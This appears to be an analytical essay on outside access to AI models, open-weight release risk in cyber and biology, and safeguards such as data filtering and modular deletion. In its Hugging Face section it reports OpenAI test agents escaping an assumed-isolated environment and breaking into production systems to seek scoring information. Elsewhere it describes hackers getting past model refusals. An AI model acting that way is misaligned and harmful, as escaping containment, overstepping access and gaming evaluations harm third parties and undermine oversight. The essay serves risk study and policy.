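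In September, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was giving her own views, thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to certify companies as safe. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy the safety methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster progress can help set standards, and people can judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

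In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough. Gyges notes that METR itself admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for accountants would probably treat some of these relationships as conflicts of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that its access means little if Anthropic can withdraw it. METR has criticised Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not made it uncritical. The comparison with bank examiners is still misleading, because examiners have legal powers over a bank and METR has none over Anthropic.

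Wider access also gives attackers more places to look for secrets. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, but it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Every evaluator that holds a company's secrets on its own computers needs security nearly as strong as the company's, which small research groups can rarely afford. Working on the company's premises and equipment avoids much of this problem but makes evaluators more dependent on the company.

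### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took a more limited approach. On 16 November, it named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine:

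- whether training encourages models to undermine human control;
- whether tests can provoke such behaviour;
- whether it has happened while OpenAI was using the models internally;
- whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on publishing what employees say could still keep important information from the public, since an employee may be the only source for how the company handled a warning.

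METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that subject. Goodfire will use interpretability methods to help monitor and correct training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work, which may well make the models safer but is a weak form of outside scrutiny.

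Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. OpenAI approves the project's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with the managers whose work they concern. But the public won't see the most worrying results if they come from the unreleased model.

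Sam Altman had pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of that pledge. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" and expects a broader assessment in early 2027. None of the four organisations had published its findings by early December. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

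### Researchers nobody selects

Companies chose these evaluators or at least agreed to give them access. Most people who study AI safety have no such agreement, and the company whose product they test may treat them as a threat. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to send requests that the chatbot's terms of service forbid. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

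*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which Southen wrote with Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, it suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, and adding a proper appeals process. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

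Companies and governments have adopted only parts of this. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the copyright rule in question. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, but the companies also set the criteria for choosing those evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise of protection that companies can adopt.

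A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment, but it doesn't ensure that the model they study will still be available next year. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much research depends on models that companies can withdraw. The researchers collected 74,029 papers on language technology published between 2018 and June 2026. They used a language model to extract the names of the AI models used in each paper, and a manual check of 100 papers found the extraction 94.6% accurate. They then looked up the official retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

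Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from at least one of these companies. Among all 20,575 papers that did so, 71.6% used a version whose retirement the provider had since announced, and 34.3% used one the provider had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result. Dong and colleagues also cite a study by Florian Angermeir and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce any of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models.

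The affected third of the papers may still have value. Some used a closed model only for a minor task, such as labelling data, and many compared several models, only one of which has disappeared. The papers also cover all of language technology, and safety is a small part of that. But Dong and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, because they could not match many vague model names to a dated version. Open weights don't guarantee careful reporting either, since 19% of the mentions of open models left out the model's size.

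OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used a major closed model, so one company's decisions affect a large part of the field. A government can also interrupt access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable model. Dong and colleagues want researchers to report the exact model version they used and how others could check the work once that version is retired. Researchers could, for example, publish the model's answers or repeat the experiment on a named open model. Published answers let others check the analysis, but not test the retired model on new questions.

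Embedded assessment doesn't solve this problem, because the assessors leave after a few weeks or months and other researchers can't repeat their experiments. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Comparing several companies' closed models would also take a separate agreement with each developer.

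Supervised access is a good substitute for open weights, and often better, when the question is about one company's newest models or how it trained them. A file of weights contains no incident reports or training records, and releasing the final o3 would not have let anyone repeat the experiments on its earlier versions. Researchers with supervised access could also answer many interpretability questions about closed models if developers allowed suitable experiments, but only a few people could investigate them.

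Supervised access is a poor substitute for open research because the developer has to guess in advance which people and questions will matter. Nobody would have chosen Andres Freund, who found the backdoor in xz, to look for it. A doctoral student with an odd idea about deception is unlikely to get one of six places at Anthropic, and without a model to experiment on, may never collect the evidence that would justify a place. Longpre and colleagues' independent selection panels would make the choice fairer, but there would still be few places.

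Most of these researchers need a capable model that they can change and keep, though not necessarily the best one available. Developers could meet part of this need by releasing the weights of older models, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. If OpenAI did the same with the models it has shut down, scientists could repeat many of the experiments that Dong and colleagues counted as lost, and attackers would gain less than they would from a new model. Researchers would still need developers' permission to study traits that appear only in the newest models.

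## Whether open models help defenders or attackers more

Criminals, like researchers, can change and keep a model once they have its weights. Whether releasing the weights helps criminals more than it helps their targets depends on the kind of attack. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach most people.

### Marginal risk in six steps

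Arguments about misuse often start from something a model can do, such as answering questions about dangerous viruses. But if anyone can find the same answers on Wikipedia, publishing the model adds little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working out the marginal risk of open models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources.
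2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven published studies of misuse, each on a different threat, against the steps in its risk assessment framework and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

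Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest case in which open models have helped attackers more than defenders. People made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with earlier AI techniques. Social media companies can remove the pictures, and a charity helps them coordinate. Open image generators added to the harm because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill can then run that version on a laptop or phone. Closed generators have filters that make this harder. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims and conclude that the marginal risk is considerable and the defences are weak. Limits on the most capable language models would not help these victims, because the image models that cause the harm are small and people already have copies.

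For cyberattacks, Kapoor and colleagues examined the automated search for software flaws. Hackers had used tools for this long before language models. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated this search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance.

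Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the comparison in step four. Opening a model adds less risk if the safeguards on a similar closed model are easy to get around.

### What hackers have used so far

There is much more evidence about cyberattacks now than in 2024, because hackers use AI constantly and sometimes leave their records exposed. Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, collected logs of hackers' conversations with AI models. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the models were mostly closed. Their safeguards gave little protection, and most hackers got past refusals without sophisticated methods. Skilled hackers gained far more from AI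 than novices, who could produce working tools but struggled to improve them.

One hacker in the Talos study gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which did the task. Such switches may well have been more common than the logs show, because Talos relied on files left behind by programs that connect to cloud-based models. It would probably have missed many people who ran an open model on their own computers.

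Other investigations also found hackers using hosted models:

- Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who relied on products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both products blocked some requests, but the attacker eventually got suggestions for making money from the stolen data. The logs don't show whether any of them worked.
- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek as an autonomous agent. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker used the company's own API. The agent's attempts failed, and all the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker had carried out by hand.
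- In August 2026 the Israeli company Dream reported a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government, in which hackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes it to open-source AI models. But the two tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which let a language model operate a computer. The hacker in the Unit 42 case had connected Hermes to a hosted model, so the names alone don't reveal whether the attackers in Taiwan had downloaded any weights.

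These cases show that hackers could do a good deal of damage without open weights, which lowers the marginal risk in step four, but they don't show that open weights are harmless. The Unit 42 case also suggests that safeguards on closed models can work. OpenAI's systems refused some of that hacker's requests and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. If closed models become harder to misuse, more attackers will have a reason to turn to open ones, and past cases will be a poor guide to how much risk an open release adds.

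### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. In July 2026, Hugging Face found that the best hosted models were no use to it during an attack.

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and put the agents in an environment it believed was isolated. From 8 July some of them got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were closed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an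 improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would score them.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It had also published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

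To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. If an analyst spent one minute on each, that would take

17,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 283 hours,

or about seven working weeks. Hugging Face first tried to give the job to leading models through commercial APIs. Anyone who wants an attack analysed has to submit the attacker's commands, and the providers' filters blocked these requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. With it, the team reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, when such work usually takes days. The logs, which contained credentials, also never left the company.

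This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable model that no provider can block. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test one before they need it. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint on to the providers. Its account is limited as evidence because its business depends on open models and because it compared GLM-5.2 with its usual methods, not with a hosted model that had not blocked its requests.

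A hosted model might have helped if a provider had vetted Hugging Face's security team in advance and relaxed the filters for it. Providers already treat customers differently. Airbus Protect (2026) notes that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to selected defensive partners. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards describes stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. Advance vetting would have solved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs to another company. Vetting also helps only organisations that enrol before an attack, and they can lose access if the provider or a government withdraws the model.

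The intrusion is much weaker evidence about whether to release more capable models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model when it came out, but rated it well below the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs, so a rule that applied only to more dangerous models would not have affected Hugging Face's response. However, defenders will want better models as attacks improve.

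The intrusion also doesn't show that closed models are as dangerous as open ones. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its products would have caught the agents' behaviour, but it wasn't running that monitoring in the test. The damage came from a failure to contain a model whose weights only OpenAI had, and limits on open release don't prevent that kind of failure.

### How long defenders have

If closed models acquire a dangerous ability first, defenders who can use them have some time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model. Estimates of closed models' lead vary, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, for both general ability and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

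| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general, though the measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so public tests probably overstate open models' abilities. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*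 (2026). Two months later Epoch AI, combining several tests, still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lead shrank by its own figures. It is less clear whether the lead has kept shrinking, because Epoch AI used different tests.

An attack on AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first foothold to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this closed model, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first to complete all the steps. If open models are six to seven months behind, one should match it between early October and early November, or in early July if the gap is three months.

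Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and later released its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, gave it ten attempts.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | 0 |
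| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 |

An open model, Kimi K3, therefore completed the attack a little over three months after the first closed model did. Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview's best result, but its average was still well below Mythos Preview's and closer to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts with a probability of

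0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

so with slightly worse luck Kimi K3 might not have completed the attack at all. And a model that succeeds 30% of the time would manage no more than one completion in about 15% of such tests, so the completions alone can't show that Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is better evidence.

An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. With a 10% chance each time, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. On a real network, however, every failed attempt might alert someone. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for the attack, and the testers gave the models their first foothold. Kimi K3's result is therefore evidence of a danger to small, badly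 protected organisations, but we can infer little from it about well-defended ones.

Meanwhile, the best closed models had moved ahead. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, they completed 28.5 steps on average, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The security company Irregular found a similar gap on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved none of them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also from Irregular, reports that OpenAI's newer closed model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult category.

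Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agrees with Western security agencies that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. That is probably true of any given ability after some months, but the delay is still useful if defenders have the better model and use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a jump in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. Developers can fix a flaw once they know about it.

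The lead does not help everyone equally. Suppose closed models are six months ahead, and an organisation needs time T to find its flaws and install the fixes. It remains exposed for

T − 6 months.

A browser maker that needs one month has time to spare. A hospital that takes a year to replace old equipment is exposed for six months, and some factory machines never get updates. An organisation without access to the best closed models can't start early by itself, but it benefits when others fix software it uses.

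Fixes can also give attackers information. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Software makers will therefore have to get fixes to users faster, however long the lead is. A developer of open models can add to the lead by staging a release, as Z.ai did when it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

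### Why biology is different

In biology, people worry most about a person or small group who wants to cause a pandemic but lacks the training. Attacks of this kind are extremely rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody. Existing protections include limits on access to dangerous microbes, checks by companies that make DNA to order, and public health services that look for outbreaks.

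The evidence that AI models add to the risk of a biological attack has grown stronger since 2024 but is still inconclusive. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from that year, by RAND and OpenAI, in which language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information for such an attack. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, differences small enough to be due to chance.

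Later models did better. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic with small groups, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. That year, Jasper Götting and colleagues also tested models on practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

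A model that writes good answers may not help novices succeed in a laboratory, where much depends on skills learned by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate from the combined results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

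These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but if open models are less than a year behind the frontier, they have since overtaken those models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky requests. Nobody has shown that this enables a novice to carry out an attack. Kapoor and colleagues also note that information may not be the main obstacle, in which case controlling materials and equipment would be more effective than restricting what models can explain.

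The case for greater caution in biology depends mainly on step five, how easily defenders could respond. Covid-19 partly supports Amodei's argument that a defence would take years. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine in December. That was exceptionally fast and relied on earlier research on related viruses. Yet at the end of 2021 only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. By comparison, an outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every week passes 100,000 in ten weeks.

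A lead of six months is therefore much less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can spend the time fixing its program, but nobody can start developing a vaccine against a virus that an attacker hasn't yet made. Governments can use the time to build defences that work against many diseases, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, better air filtration and systems that detect unfamiliar viruses in sewage. Most of these take years to put in place, so delaying the release of one model by a few months would help little unless governments were already building them.

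The two fields also differ in how quickly people can correct a mistaken judgement. Hackers attack computers every day, so if an open model makes them much more effective, investigators will probably find out within months. Biological attacks are too rare to give that kind of feedback, which also makes it easy to exaggerate the danger.

Open models also help defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. Hugging Face's investigators needed help within hours and had to submit material that looked like an attack. Filters on hosted models can obstruct vaccine researchers in the same way, but most of their work is slow enough for a provider to check who they are and grant an exception. A model with strong hacking skills and little knowledge of dangerous viruses could therefore be worth releasing after a short delay to give defenders a head start, while one with the opposite strengths might not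 be worth releasing at all.

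## Whether an open model can be made safe to release

A developer whose model contains too much information about dangerous viruses can keep it closed or try to build a version without that information. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the usual safeguard, isn't enough for an open model, because anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Nobody can recall the released copies, so a safeguard has to be in place before release and keep working when other people can modify the model.

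### Leaving knowledge out

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but usually leaves the knowledge in its weights, and unlearning often leaves it there too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep a model from learning dangerous material. EleutherAI, which took part in the study, gives the example of a model with no knowledge of how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. An attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take more effort than recovering knowledge already in the weights.

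The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To decide what to leave out, it had Meta's Llama 3.3 list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, or 8.42% of those in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

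To assess safety, the team measured knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, using WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers to each question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

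The researchers found that the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filters also removed many harmless documents, and standard tests may not show everything the models lost as a result.

The team then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps (single adjustments of the weights), whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Further training on harmless material didn't give the models this knowledge either, although it quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. Filtering is therefore useful for a hospital or company that wants to adapt a model without accidentally undoing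 its safeguards.

In absolute terms the protection is modest, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The attack used only

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

as many tokens as the original training, and ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker who can manage that can probably afford to continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

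The filtering also failed when someone supplied the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a passage with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring for a more capable model, which might combine dozens of papers that a novice couldn't follow.

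Their models could not settle that question because they had not been trained to follow instructions and were less capable than other open models of their size.

Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the studies so far that leaving out a whole scientific field can give durable protection, while filtering out toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. One possible reason is that precise facts appear in few documents, whereas a model can learn toxic language from almost any source. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering could therefore help a developer build a model that is good at finding software flaws but lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses, though it is much less clear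 that it could do the reverse.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a single model with one set of abilities. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology. To serve both the laboratory and everyone else, a developer would have to train two models, which is too expensive at the frontier.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way to get both from one training run. The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds small groups of weights, or modules, to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment the layer's output was

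core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + m₃ × nuclear(x) + m₄ × Lisp(x),

where x is the layer's input, each m is 1 or 0, and Lisp is a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module learns from every such text, but the core learns from only about half of them, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. A developer can then delete that module's weights before publishing the model and keep a complete copy for vetted users.

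Roland and colleagues used a *compute ratio* to measure how much virology knowledge remained after the deletion. The ratio is the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to predict virology text as well as the modified model did. A ratio of 1 means the deletion had no effect, and 0.6 means the modified model predicted virology text as well as the ordinary one had 60% of the way through training.

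With models of 800 million weights, deleting modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and took a fifth of the training compute. When only half the data had labels saying which subject it belonged to, deleting modules worked better than filtering, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the deleted subjects compared with 0.85. Filtering did worse because it let unlabelled virology text through to the whole model. GRAM let all the modules learn from unlabelled text, and the relevant one seems to have absorbed most of it. Handling unlabelled text well matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

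A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance. Models learn quickly at first and then slowly, so 40% less training may make little difference. Suppose a model's prediction error falls in proportion to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1. At 60% of the way through, the error is only

0.6^(−0.1) ≈ 1.05

times its final value. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio on deleted subjects fell as size increased, which is encouraging. But Roland and colleagues add that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

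GRAM's developers tested further training with only about 500,000 tokens, roughly 1/600 of what *Deep Ignorance* used. They also don't know whether teaching a model to follow instructions would blur the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, adds that future models might work out the missing knowledge for themselves. GRAM is therefore a promising way to make filtering cheaper and more flexible, but it does not yet justify releasing a frontier model.

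### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer can attack its own model before release to see how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the larger of these two open models. The first was whether attackers could train it to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking under the company's safety framework. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

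Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They took the role of a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they made private versions of gpt-oss that hardly ever refused and were as good as possible at biology or hacking. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

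The worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best open model on these tests, but on most of them another open model was already about as good as gpt-oss without the extra training. It scored below o3 in hacking, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the company released it.

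The comparison may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. But attackers with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they run such tests, because otherwise nobody can compare the results. The three studies differ in how much effort they assume an attacker will make.

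| Study | Size of model | Further training by the assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | Up to 5 billion weights | About 0.5 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | About 305 million tokens |
| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion weights | Computing worth at least $1 million |

Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A failed attack proves only that one group of testers couldn't make that attack work.

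The gpt-oss study also gives a less favourable picture of filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biosecurity text from the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the results of filtering may depend on the method. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every document that mentions certain terms, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered its data is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also says what it removed and tests the effect.

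The answer to OpenAI's second question depends on which models are already public, so it changes with every strong release. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test where 80 indicates serious danger, and developers accept any release that adds no more than four points. Five successive releases could each pass and together reach 80. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. A developer that compared its new model only with other open models could therefore have justified releasing one much more capable than gpt-oss.

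### The safeguards on GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, so its safeguards indicated what a leading open developer would provide. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack and stated no bad intention. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, though fewer than other Chinese models.

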